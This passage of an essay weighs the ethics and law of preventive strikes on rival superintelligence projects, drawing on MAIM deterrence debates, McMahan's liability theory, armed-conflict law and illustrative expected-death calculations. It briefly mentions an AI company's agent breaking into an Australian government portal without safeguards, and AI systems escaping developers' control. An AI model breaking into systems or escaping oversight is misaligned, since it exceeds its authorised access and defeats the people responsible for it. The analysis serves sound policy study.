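Suppose first that other states fear the builder will succeed, keep control of its superintelligence and use it to dominate them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique of *Superintelligence Strategy* published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. It calls threats to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive".

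Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power. They conclude that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and threatening to sabotage it can be a proportionate response.

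Rehman and his co-authors are right that the threat is coercive in the ordinary sense, since coercing people means making a demand and threatening them if they refuse. A state that threatens sabotage demands that its rival stop, whereas a state quietly building a superintelligence has not yet demanded anything. But coercion can be justified, as when a government warns an invading army to turn back, because the army has no right to be there. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need to show that the state building the superintelligence is already doing something wrong.

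Most of Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence concerns the power that a superintelligence would give its owner. They add that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully. This explains why other states would be afraid, but a state does not commit an act of war by becoming powerful. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and few people think this gave the Soviet Union a right to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a few atomic bombs did not confer total dominance. That would mean the danger from a superintelligence is greater, but it would not show that the builder intended to use its power against anyone.

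The phrase "bid for dominance" implies an intention that the government may not have. A government might race to build a superintelligence only because it fears that its rival will build one first, and each side could then accuse the other of aggression with equal justice. The charge would be much more plausible if its leaders announced an intention to rule everyone else. If they used a half-finished system to demand territory, coercion would already have begun, and other states could respond to that. But Hendrycks and Khoja would most clearly permit disruption when a rival starts an intelligence recursion, which a government might do as readily out of fear as out of ambition.

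They argue that if a rival fortifies its project and rejects demands for transparency even after milder sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Refusing all inspection is some evidence of bad intentions, though governments also refuse to protect trade secrets. Fortifying a laboratory that foreigners have begun to sabotage is hardly evidence at all, because a peaceful government would do it too.

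Hendrycks and Khoja admit that most people do not yet regard building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the future, but if the norm does not exist yet, rivals cannot fairly punish a government for breaking it by building a superintelligence today. States could openly adopt such a rule and apply it to themselves as well, and a state that defied it would then have weaker grounds for objecting to punishment.

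Rehman and his colleagues also worried that a state might attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their own proposal. That may be a fair defense of the proposal, but it would not excuse a government that killed people at a laboratory far from building a superintelligence.

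Two of the three RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, drawing on how the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry. If a country could make itself resilient enough to survive a rival's lead, it could not claim that sabotage was its last resort. But nobody knows whether any country could withstand a superintelligence, so this part of the dispute again depends on whether dominance would be total.

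### Liability for a danger that nobody intends

If the danger is an accident rather than a bid for dominance, the case for force has to rest on the developers' recklessness. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks what could justify the intentional killing in a preventive war. As a leading revisionist just war theorist, he looks at what each person killed has done.

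He considers four possible justifications. The victims might deserve to die or might have consented to being killed, but neither is plausible in a preventive war. That leaves liability and the lesser evil. If people are liable to a harm, inflicting it does not wrong them. Under a lesser-evil justification, the victims keep their rights, but the attacker may override those rights to prevent something much worse, and owes compensation to any survivors.

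A lesser-evil justification is hard to establish. An attack that kills people who are not liable has to save more people than it kills if their deaths are a side effect, and substantially more if their deaths are the means of saving the others. The deaths in a preventive war are nearly certain and the benefits are speculative, so McMahan thinks that only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify one on this ground. That rules out almost every preventive war in history, but perhaps not one against an AI program that might kill everyone, depending on how reliable the estimates of that risk are. A liability justification would not need so large a danger, but it would require developers who had made themselves liable.

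McMahan argues that people can be liable for harm they have not yet done. On his view, someone who forms the intention to murder a person next week has already raised that person's risk of being murdered, and the victim may kill him now if that is her only chance to stop him. McMahan thinks the same can hold when the would-be murderer is still deliberating and the risk has risen from near zero to 10 percent.

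One might object that the man should have a chance to change his mind, which is also a common reason for waiting until an attack is imminent. McMahan answers that an innocent person should not have to bear the risk to give someone else that chance. But the man in his example is thinking about murder, while engineers who start an intelligence recursion usually don't want to kill anyone, so they look more like people who endanger others by accident.

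Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of his own. In a standard example, you are at the bottom of a well, and someone throws an innocent man down it. He will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun as he falls. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

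In McMahan's own example, a careful driver with a well-maintained car sets off for the cinema, and a freak event sends the car toward a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. Her case falls between those of the falling man and the murderer, because she has done nothing blameworthy but chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. McMahan thinks this choice makes it fair that she should die rather than the pedestrian, though he acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

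A developer who starts a recursion with weak safeguards, after colleagues have warned that it could escape control, has much less excuse than the careful driver. If the driver is liable, the developer surely is too. Even people who think the driver is not liable, because she is blameless, could accept that a reckless developer is liable. A negligent developer, who failed to notice a danger he should have noticed, falls somewhere between the driver and the reckless developer.

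The comparison also shows that an attacker needs evidence that a particular project is heading for disaster, which most cases for preventive force lack. The pedestrian may defend himself against the car coming at him, but he may not shoot a motorist backing out of her garage just because all driving is a little dangerous. Similarly, the general riskiness of AI research does not make every AI researcher liable to attack.

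According to McMahan, liability also depends on the facts, not on what anyone reasonably believed. Suppose a government bombs a laboratory because good evidence suggests that the lab's AI system will escape control. The engineers may have been liable if their work was as dangerous as the evidence suggested, even though they sincerely believed it was safe. They were not liable if the work was less dangerous than that, however reasonable the government's fear.

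Some people bear responsibility for looking dangerous. McMahan imagines a horror fan whose friends surprise him by hiring a masked actor to burst in. The fan believes he is about to die and shoots the actor. McMahan finds it hard to accept that the actor was liable to be killed, but thinks that people who knowingly give others good reason to make such a mistake may have less ground for complaint. An AI company that boasts that recursive self-improvement is near and hides everything else might be in a similar position, though its cleaners would not be.

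### Leaders, engineers and soldiers

In an ordinary preventive war, the target state's political leaders are most responsible for the danger because they plan the aggression, but the bombs mostly fall on soldiers who may know nothing about the plan. McMahan argues that even soldiers at home bases in peacetime can be liable to attack. They chose to join, though often under pressure, and their government is going to order them to fight an unjust war. If they would obey, as almost all soldiers do, they already contribute to the danger.

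AI engineers resemble these soldiers in some ways. They chose their jobs, and several heads of AI companies have warned publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, so new recruits can foresee the risk. Engineers may even be more directly connected to the danger, because an engineer working on a recursion is already producing the threat, while a soldier still has to decide to fight. But McMahan considers it worse to risk having to kill innocent people intentionally, as soldiers do, than to risk killing them by accident. Soldiers also take an oath of obedience, whereas engineers can usually resign, and some have.

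Some engineers joined to make the systems safer. On McMahan's view, good motives alone do not remove liability, because liability depends on the effect of a person's work. An engineer whose safeguards reduce the chance of disaster is not contributing to the danger, and killing her might increase it.

Critics of McMahan's theory have raised a dilemma that applies here. If a small contribution to a wrongful threat makes someone liable to be killed, a great many civilians are liable, including the electricians who wire a data center and perhaps the customers who pay for it. If liability requires a large contribution, most of the engineers aren't liable either. A defender of preventive force could reasonably require a large contribution and focus on the few people who knowingly order dangerous work. But a bomb cannot kill only those few, and some of them probably work in an office hundreds of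 miles from the data center.

Liability is also always liability to a particular harm. McMahan treats necessity as part of liability, so nobody is liable to be killed if something milder would remove the danger. The director of a reckless project might be liable to lose his chips, his data and his job without being liable to be killed. His recklessness is therefore a better argument for destroying equipment than for killing people, although disabling a large laboratory's machines may itself be dangerous.

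### Whose developers would be liable first

If people become liable by exposing foreigners to the risk of a runaway AI, American developers will probably become liable before the ones Washington has in mind. American companies are ahead, so their systems are likely to become dangerous first, and an American company's agent broke into the Australian portal. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion would justifiably alarm even a country's allies. An argument that made Chinese developers liable to an American attack would also make American developers liable to attack by China, and possibly by Australia.

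An American official could reply that American safeguards are better. That would matter if it were true and other countries could check it, but the OpenAI agent had been running without the safeguards of the company's public models. Without such a difference, neither government may attack the other's program to protect outsiders while continuing to endanger them just as much itself, in the same way that a motorist racing through a town may not shoot a rival racer to protect pedestrians and then drive on at the same speed.

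A country with no advanced AI program has a better claim against a state that endangers outsiders than a country that runs one, because it bears part of the risk and imposes none. The same is true of a country that has given up its program under a moratorium. But these are mostly the countries least able to attack anyone, and even they would have to distinguish between a state and the people in it. A state can owe compensation for its companies' conduct, as Canada did for damage from the Trail smelter, without making every citizen or employee liable to attack.

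### When a data center is a lawful target

Most governments would apply the law of armed conflict, not McMahan's philosophy. This law binds both sides equally, whoever was right to go to war, and it would apply if one state bombed another's data center, even if the two had been at peace. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.

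On March 1, 2026, Iran struck Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf, an early test of how the rule applies. Drones hit two centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the drone that damaged a third, in Bahrain, may have hit something nearby.

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network. Amazon keeps these zones separate so that one can take over if another fails. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still patchy on March 11.

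Under the accepted definition, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether a data center meets this definition depends on how armed forces use it now or intend to use it later. A center that processes intelligence or runs targeting software for an army would qualify, unlike one that only stores personnel files for a civilian agency.

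Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. If that was the real reason, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker must establish that a target is military before hitting it. Just Security finds it more likely that Iran suspected military use. Amazon sells cloud services to the American military, but that doesn't establish that the military uses a particular building, and there is no public evidence that American forces used these centers. The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher quoted by Euronews (2026), thought the centers were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful.

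Iran later published a list of other targets, including facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. According to Dawn, Iran argued that they were legitimate because they served as "functional extensions of adversarial power". *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports a similar view from David Deptula, a retired American general, who thinks the Gulf strikes prove that data centers are an extension of national power. He was arguing that America should build more of them, but Iran could cite the same claim to defend its choice of targets. The legal test is narrower than contributing to national power, because that standard would also make ports, universities and most large factories lawful targets.

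An AI program built for commercial purposes would probably not qualify as a military objective, even if it was close to a superintelligence, because its contribution to military action has to be real, not hypothetical. The fear that an army might one day use the result is hypothetical unless there is good evidence that the army plans to. Just Security adds that a data center must be in military use or have a planned military use, and that having trained a military AI system in the past is not enough. So during a war, a rival could lawfully attack a center that was training a system for the enemy's missile forces, but would have trouble justifying an attack on one training a general model for sale.

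The danger of an accident fits the test even less well. A civilian laboratory that is about to lose control of its system contributes nothing to anyone's military action. A government that bombed the laboratory could at best claim that breaking the rules was excusable as the lesser evil.

### The people who share the building

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, a whole building can become a military objective once part of it makes an effective contribution to military action. The attacker must still follow the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

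States disagree about what counts as civilian harm in that calculation. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that they regard as a single military objective, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. On its view, an attacker would have to count damage to servers it knew served only banks or hospitals, and consider a narrower method if one would work. Neither side counts inconvenience, so a customer who could not reach her bank for a week would not affect the calculation unless, for instance, she went hungry. Both would count a patient's death if it was a foreseeable result of a hospital losing its systems.

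Civilian deaths from a strike on a data center are hard to foresee. Outsiders rarely know which services a data center hosts, partly because its owners keep that secret for security. A government planning a preventive strike would know even less about a rival's most closely guarded AI laboratory, so its estimate of civilian harm would be largely guesswork.

The status of the workers is also uncertain. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Dawn, drawing on experts at West Point's Lieber Institute, asks whether an engineer does so by writing code for a military AI system, and whether she remains a target for as long as the army uses it. Lawyers have traditionally treated workers in a weapons factory as civilians, who risk being killed when an enemy bombs the factory but may not be targeted at home. There seems to be little reason to give someone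 improving a commercial language model less protection.

Comparing the legal categories with McMahan's account shows how often they diverge.

| Person | Liable to be killed, on McMahan's reasoning? | Status in the law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Official or executive who orders a recursion despite serious warnings | Possibly, if the danger is real and nothing milder would stop it | Civilian, unless part of the military command |
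| Engineer who runs it | Possibly, depending on contribution and choice | Civilian, unless directly participating in hostilities |
| Engineer who works only on safeguards | Probably not | Usually civilian |
| Soldier who guards the gate | Doubtful, especially if conscripted | Lawful target once armed conflict begins |
| Construction worker or cleaner | No, unless even tiny contributions count | Civilian |
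| Patient whose hospital uses the same computers | No | Civilian |

The soldier's case is the oddest. *The Ethics of Killing in War*, by McMahan, explains that in the traditional theory "innocent" means roughly "currently harmless". A soldier in peacetime threatens nobody, so he should be innocent when the first bomb falls. Yet if the bomb counts as the start of a war, he becomes a legitimate target because his army is now at war. McMahan says this credits the attacker's leaders with powers of "moral alchemy", since they would have stripped the soldier of his rights without his doing anything.

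McMahan does not rule out killing people who are not liable. He imagines a pilot who is about to bomb enemy soldiers on their way to a vicious siege when he learns that they have dressed a few civilian hostages in uniform. The pilot cannot tell the hostages from the soldiers, but he does not intend to kill the hostages, and whether he may drop the bombs depends on whether their deaths would be proportionate. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory where a few reckless directors worked among hundreds of cleaners, guards and safety researchers. An attack there would be much harder to justify as proportionate, because most of the people in the laboratory, unlike most of those the pilot would bomb, are not liable.

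The builder also has duties toward these people. A state must take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attack, for example by keeping military computing apart from hospital and banking data. South Korea has a separate defense data center, and when North Korea attacked the center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. A government that ran a military superintelligence project on the same machines as its hospitals would share the blame if patients died in an attack, but the attacker would still have to count those deaths among the attack's harms.

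## Whether an attack would prevent more harm than it caused

An attack on an AI laboratory might kill a few hundred people in and around the building. It could also lead to a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions, or prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise kill everyone. Necessity, prospect of success and proportionality all depend on how likely these outcomes are, so it is easiest to assess all three in one calculation. The attacker estimates how much danger the attack would remove and how much harm it would do, then makes the same estimates for every milder measure.

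### What would tempt leaders to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied whether states will attack each other's AI programs, which is a separate question from whether they should. They examined three scenarios and judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this finding to preventive attacks in general.

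As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, their analysis rests on four variables:

- how the state expects the balance of power to shift;
- how well each way of preventing the shift would work;
- what each would cost;
- whether leaders think the rival will eventually fight them or make excessive demands.

Leaders are most tempted to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. They are less tempted if they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because then they have time to catch up. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a related study, notes that uncertainty might add to the pressure to attack but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

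A leader who weighs these variables is mostly considering harm to their own country, although the variables resemble the just-war conditions. Proportionality also requires counting the harm to foreign engineers, patients and neighbors. A belief that AGI will be decisive makes an attack more likely, whether or not the belief is true.

Burdette and Demelash consider an attack more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one, but such an attack is also harder to justify. The state would not be protecting itself from domination, and it could hardly cite the risk of an accident, since its own AGI poses the same risk.

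### Seeing what a rival is doing

An attacker has to know that a project is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough. Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

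Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for analysts to recognize, and that they have many laboratories to watch. At least a dozen in the United States were developing leading models when he wrote. He thinks American spies have a harder job than Chinese ones, because Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance, although many of those firms publish their models.

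Spying can also make things worse. A government that catches foreign agents in a laboratory can't easily tell whether they came to check its progress or to steal its research. It might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is, which would make its rival less likely to trust reassuring evidence.

Arnold worries that a government could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI program. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead. Each government also knows that the other could overestimate the threat and attack, so it might attack first.

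Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are hard to hide because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also guard their information so badly that a capable government can get it.

A rival state's intelligence about a laboratory's buildings is probably accurate. But whether an attack is justified depends on what the next system will be able to do and whether its safeguards will hold. The engineers may not know that themselves, so a spy who stole all their files would learn only what they believed. Rivals would probably also have the least information when they most needed it, because laboratories would improve their security once they expected an attack.

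### How much an attack would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined government. The government could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere, and might eventually spread the work over many sites or protect it underground. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

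Mazarr's objection is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. If only one project had begun an intelligence recursion, the attacker might need to hit only a few sites, at least until the developers moved elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that protecting a project would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its competitors, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

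Both sides expect an attack to delay a dangerous AI project, and they disagree mainly about how long the delay would be. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off such projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Past attacks on nuclear facilities also mostly delayed programs when those programs were large and spread out.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Slower development should therefore help them. But a government whose laboratory had just been bombed might move the work somewhere secret and drop the safety research to make up for lost time, which could make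 the delayed system more dangerous.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and China is considering sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

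The last of the three estimates is the most worrying for a government deciding whether to attack, because it leaves a 40 percent chance that the Americans would not back down even after attacks that had set them back six months. These are one researcher's guesses. He treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a strong American response.

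### The risk of a wider war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They think a government that expected to fall under a rival's power would have strong incentives for sabotage and perhaps missile strikes. They also think AI could make any crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous. It might help a state locate its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would give the enemy a reason to launch before losing them. It could also speed up decisions, leaving less time for the two sides to talk.

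Even an attack without missiles might provoke nuclear retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders considering such an attack might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that escalation is unavoidable if states fail to cooperate, and that rules about sabotage make it less chaotic. That may justify having rules, but a president considering a particular strike still has to compare ordering it with not ordering it.

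How much an attacker gains by taking this risk depends partly on whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. To disarm a nuclear power in one blow, a state would need to carry out an enormously complex operation it could never test under real conditions, against an enemy using decoys and backup systems. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has less to fear from a rival's AGI, and the case for an attack is weaker.

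If a nuclear-armed rival's superintelligence could disable the attacker's nuclear deterrent, the attacker has more to gain from a preventive strike. But it would have to strike before the rival finishes the superintelligence, while both sides' nuclear arsenals still work, so it would be risking a nuclear war to avoid losing its deterrent.

### Milder measures

Even an attack that did more good than harm would be unnecessary if something less harmful would work about as well. Theft might be one such alternative. A reader defending MAIM argued in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing a rival's model is a way to stop the rival from getting far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently prevent a capable state from doing this. Theft kills nobody, so a state that fears domination would have to explain why it needed to bomb instead. But theft would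 make things worse for a state that fears an accident, because a second government would then have a system it might lose control of.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and that they work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He knows that neither country would trust such a promise very far, so he also wants the United States to improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI and protect its infrastructure much better. His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains an absolute advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, Mazarr's plan could fail when it was most needed.

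Frelinger and Mueller rely even more on resilience. Their "Rideout" strategy is meant to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without disaster, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Because it would not try to win the race or slow it down, the strategy does little to prevent an accident abroad.

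Resilience also makes attacks less tempting. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that countries build dispersed and well-protected data centers, so that a few strikes cannot stop a program. MAIM's supporters instead want projects to remain easy to disable. Someone worried about war has a strong reason to favor protecting data centers. But if a government was about to lose control of its AI, the same protection would make it harder for other countries to stop the program.

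A verified agreement could deal with both domination and accidents, because it could keep either side from starting a recursion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to illustrate the difficulty. Two states get 3 points each if neither races to AGI. If both race, they get 2 points each on the usual view, but allowing for catastrophic risks reduces this to 1. A state that races alone still gets 4 points, while the other gets none. Only the order of these numbers matters. Both states do better if both keep the agreement than if both race, but each has a reason to cheat if it can't check on the other.

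Checking would be hard. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through special hardware. That might make inspections less intrusive, but a rule about military systems would not necessarily cover a commercial laboratory, which could also start recursive self-improvement.

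Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is somewhat more hopeful. He models the race using game theory and finds that shared dangers, such as misaligned or stolen AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja want verification too, including inspections and ways to confirm where chips are. They doubt governments will accept it without pressure, and they see the threat of sabotage as the most realistic way to bring about an agreement.

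They may be right that some pressure is needed, but before a government threatens anyone, it can offer to limit its own program in return for an agreement. Delaney thinks if China was worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. A government that refused to make such an offer could hardly claim that an attack was its last resort.

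### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose a foreign AI project has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. A strike would reduce that chance by a tenth, perhaps because it has a 50 percent chance of delaying the project by a year and the extra year has a 20 percent chance of preventing the disaster. The strike also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people.

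The strike reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, which saves 16 million expected lives. The risk of war adds 25 million expected deaths, so the strike does more harm than good. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and everything else stays the same, the strike saves 80 million expected lives and prevents more harm than it causes.

| Chance that the project kills everyone | Expected lives saved by the strike | Balance if the chance of war is 5% | Balance if the chance of war is 20% |
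|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | −17 million | −92 million |
| 2% | 16 million | −9 million | −84 million |
| 5% | 40 million | +15 million | −60 million |
| 10% | 80 million | +55 million | −20 million |

In general, the strike is expected to save more lives than it takes if *p* × *r* × *N* is greater than *q* × *W*. Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that chance that the strike removes, *N* is the number of people at risk, *q* is the chance of war and *W* is the number of people the war would kill. With a 5 percent chance of war, the two sides are equal when the chance of catastrophe is about 3.1 percent. Two well-informed advisers could easily estimate the chance of catastrophe at 2 and 4 percent, and would then give opposite advice.

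The share of the danger that the strike removes, *r*, is just as important and may be even harder to estimate. If other laboratories are close behind, stopping one project removes little of the total danger. If the survivors resume the work with less care, *r* could be negative, and the strike would lead to more deaths even if no war followed.

The formula leaves out deaths from the strike itself, which are few by comparison, and does not give intended killing the extra weight that most philosophers would. The necessity requirement makes the test even harder to pass, because the strike must also do better than less harmful alternatives. In the most favorable case in the table, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of war, the strike would save a net 55 million lives in expectation. An agreement with no risk of war would save more if it removed 7 percent of the danger,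 compared with the strike's 10 percent.

### False alarms

In the example so far, the attacker has found the right project. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that intelligence services are watching 1,000 suspect projects, of which 5 percent are dangerous. They correctly identify 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 90 percent of the harmless ones.

They correctly identify 45 of the 50 dangerous projects but wrongly label 95 of the 950 harmless ones as dangerous. A government that struck every project labeled dangerous would carry out 140 strikes, and 95 of them, about two in three, would hit harmless projects. Even an intelligence service with an excellent record would be wrong about most of its targets, because harmless projects are so much more common.

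These errors greatly weaken the case for striking. Suppose each dangerous project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A strike on one would save 80 million expected lives, but since only about a third of the strikes hit dangerous projects, the average strike saves about 26 million. Each strike still causes 25 million expected deaths through the risk of war, because a country whose harmless laboratory has been bombed is at least as likely to retaliate. Even in the most favorable case in the table, a strike now prevents barely more expected deaths than it causes.

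Better evidence would make mistaken strikes less common. If a second source was also right 90 percent of the time and made its errors independently, and a government struck only when both sources agreed, about one in five of its strikes would hit a harmless project. The government would also miss more dangerous projects. But sources that look independent often aren't, as the United States discovered with its prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

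### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in March 2003, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories appeared to have several sources, but it rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

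Before the Iraq war, most US intelligence agencies believed Iraq had bought certain aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to rockets. American officials then described the evidence to the public with more confidence than was justified.

The agencies had reasons for suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than Washington knew, and the agencies did not want to miss another one. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, and he seems to have wanted Iran to believe that he might still have forbidden weapons. This history helps explain why American intelligence, which had underestimated the danger in 1991, overestimated it in 2003.

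The war also failed the test of necessity. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The inspectors wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

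Governments sometimes get such things right, as Israel apparently did about the Syrian reactor in 2007. But inspectors could check whether Iraq had certain weapons and factories, whereas a dispute over an AI program would be about what a system might soon be able to do, and there would be no inspectors.

The Iraq war also grew out of a habit of treating small risks as certainties. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. This rule makes the expected benefit of acting look a hundred times larger than it is. In the illustrative table, a strike against a 1 percent danger causes 17 million more expected deaths than it prevents, even at the lower risk of war.

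### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years, about 100 trillion people would live in that period. Reducing the risk by 0.2 percentage points, as the strike does on the original figures, would then save about 200 billion expected lives, and the 25 million expected deaths from a war would barely change the comparison.

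Some philosophers think the calculation should include future generations. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of humanity, mainly because it would prevent all later human history. Others think that nobody wrongs people by failing to bring them into existence. On that view, extinction is terrible chiefly for the people who die in it, and the calculation should include only the 8 billion people alive today.

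The disagreement is especially important for a government that proposes to kill. The guards and engineers in the laboratory exist and have a right not to be killed. It is much less clear that people who may never be born have a right that could outweigh it. A defender of the strike could answer that it is the lesser evil, since lesser-evil reasoning may count benefits that nobody has a right to. But with 100 trillion lives at stake, the same reasoning would approve a strike that lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million, even if the risk of a war that killed 500 million people stayed the same. Many people would doubt the reasoning because it leads to this conclusion.

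Even someone who counts future people fully need not favor the strike, because a nuclear war could also end humanity or leave it permanently worse off. In the example, the strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If 4 percent of such wars led to extinction, the risk of war would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, as much as the strike removes. Nobody knows whether the share is above or below 4 percent.

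Delaney also considers what sort of future would follow. In his framework, the value of a joint slowdown depends on the chance of making AI safe with the extra time, and on how good a future shared by the United States and China would be. The value of an unrestrained American race depends on the chance of making AI safe without that time, and on how good a future dominated by the United States would be. He notes that reasonable people disagree greatly about all of these factors. An American and a Chinese official could agree about every technical risk and still reach opposite conclusions because each preferred a future led by their own country.

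### Killing on a disputed estimate

Governments often act on uncertain estimates. For example, they build flood barriers without knowing when the next major flood will come, and waiting for certainty would be foolish. So disagreement among experts about superintelligence is not, by itself, enough reason to reject every precaution.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often such projects end in disaster. Flood engineers, by contrast, can consult centuries of records and correct their estimates as new floods occur. An estimate of a 2 percent or 10 percent chance of disaster is someone's judgment, based on arguments and evidence from weaker systems. Even if that judgment is careful, a government that acted on it would have no good way of finding out whether it was wrong.

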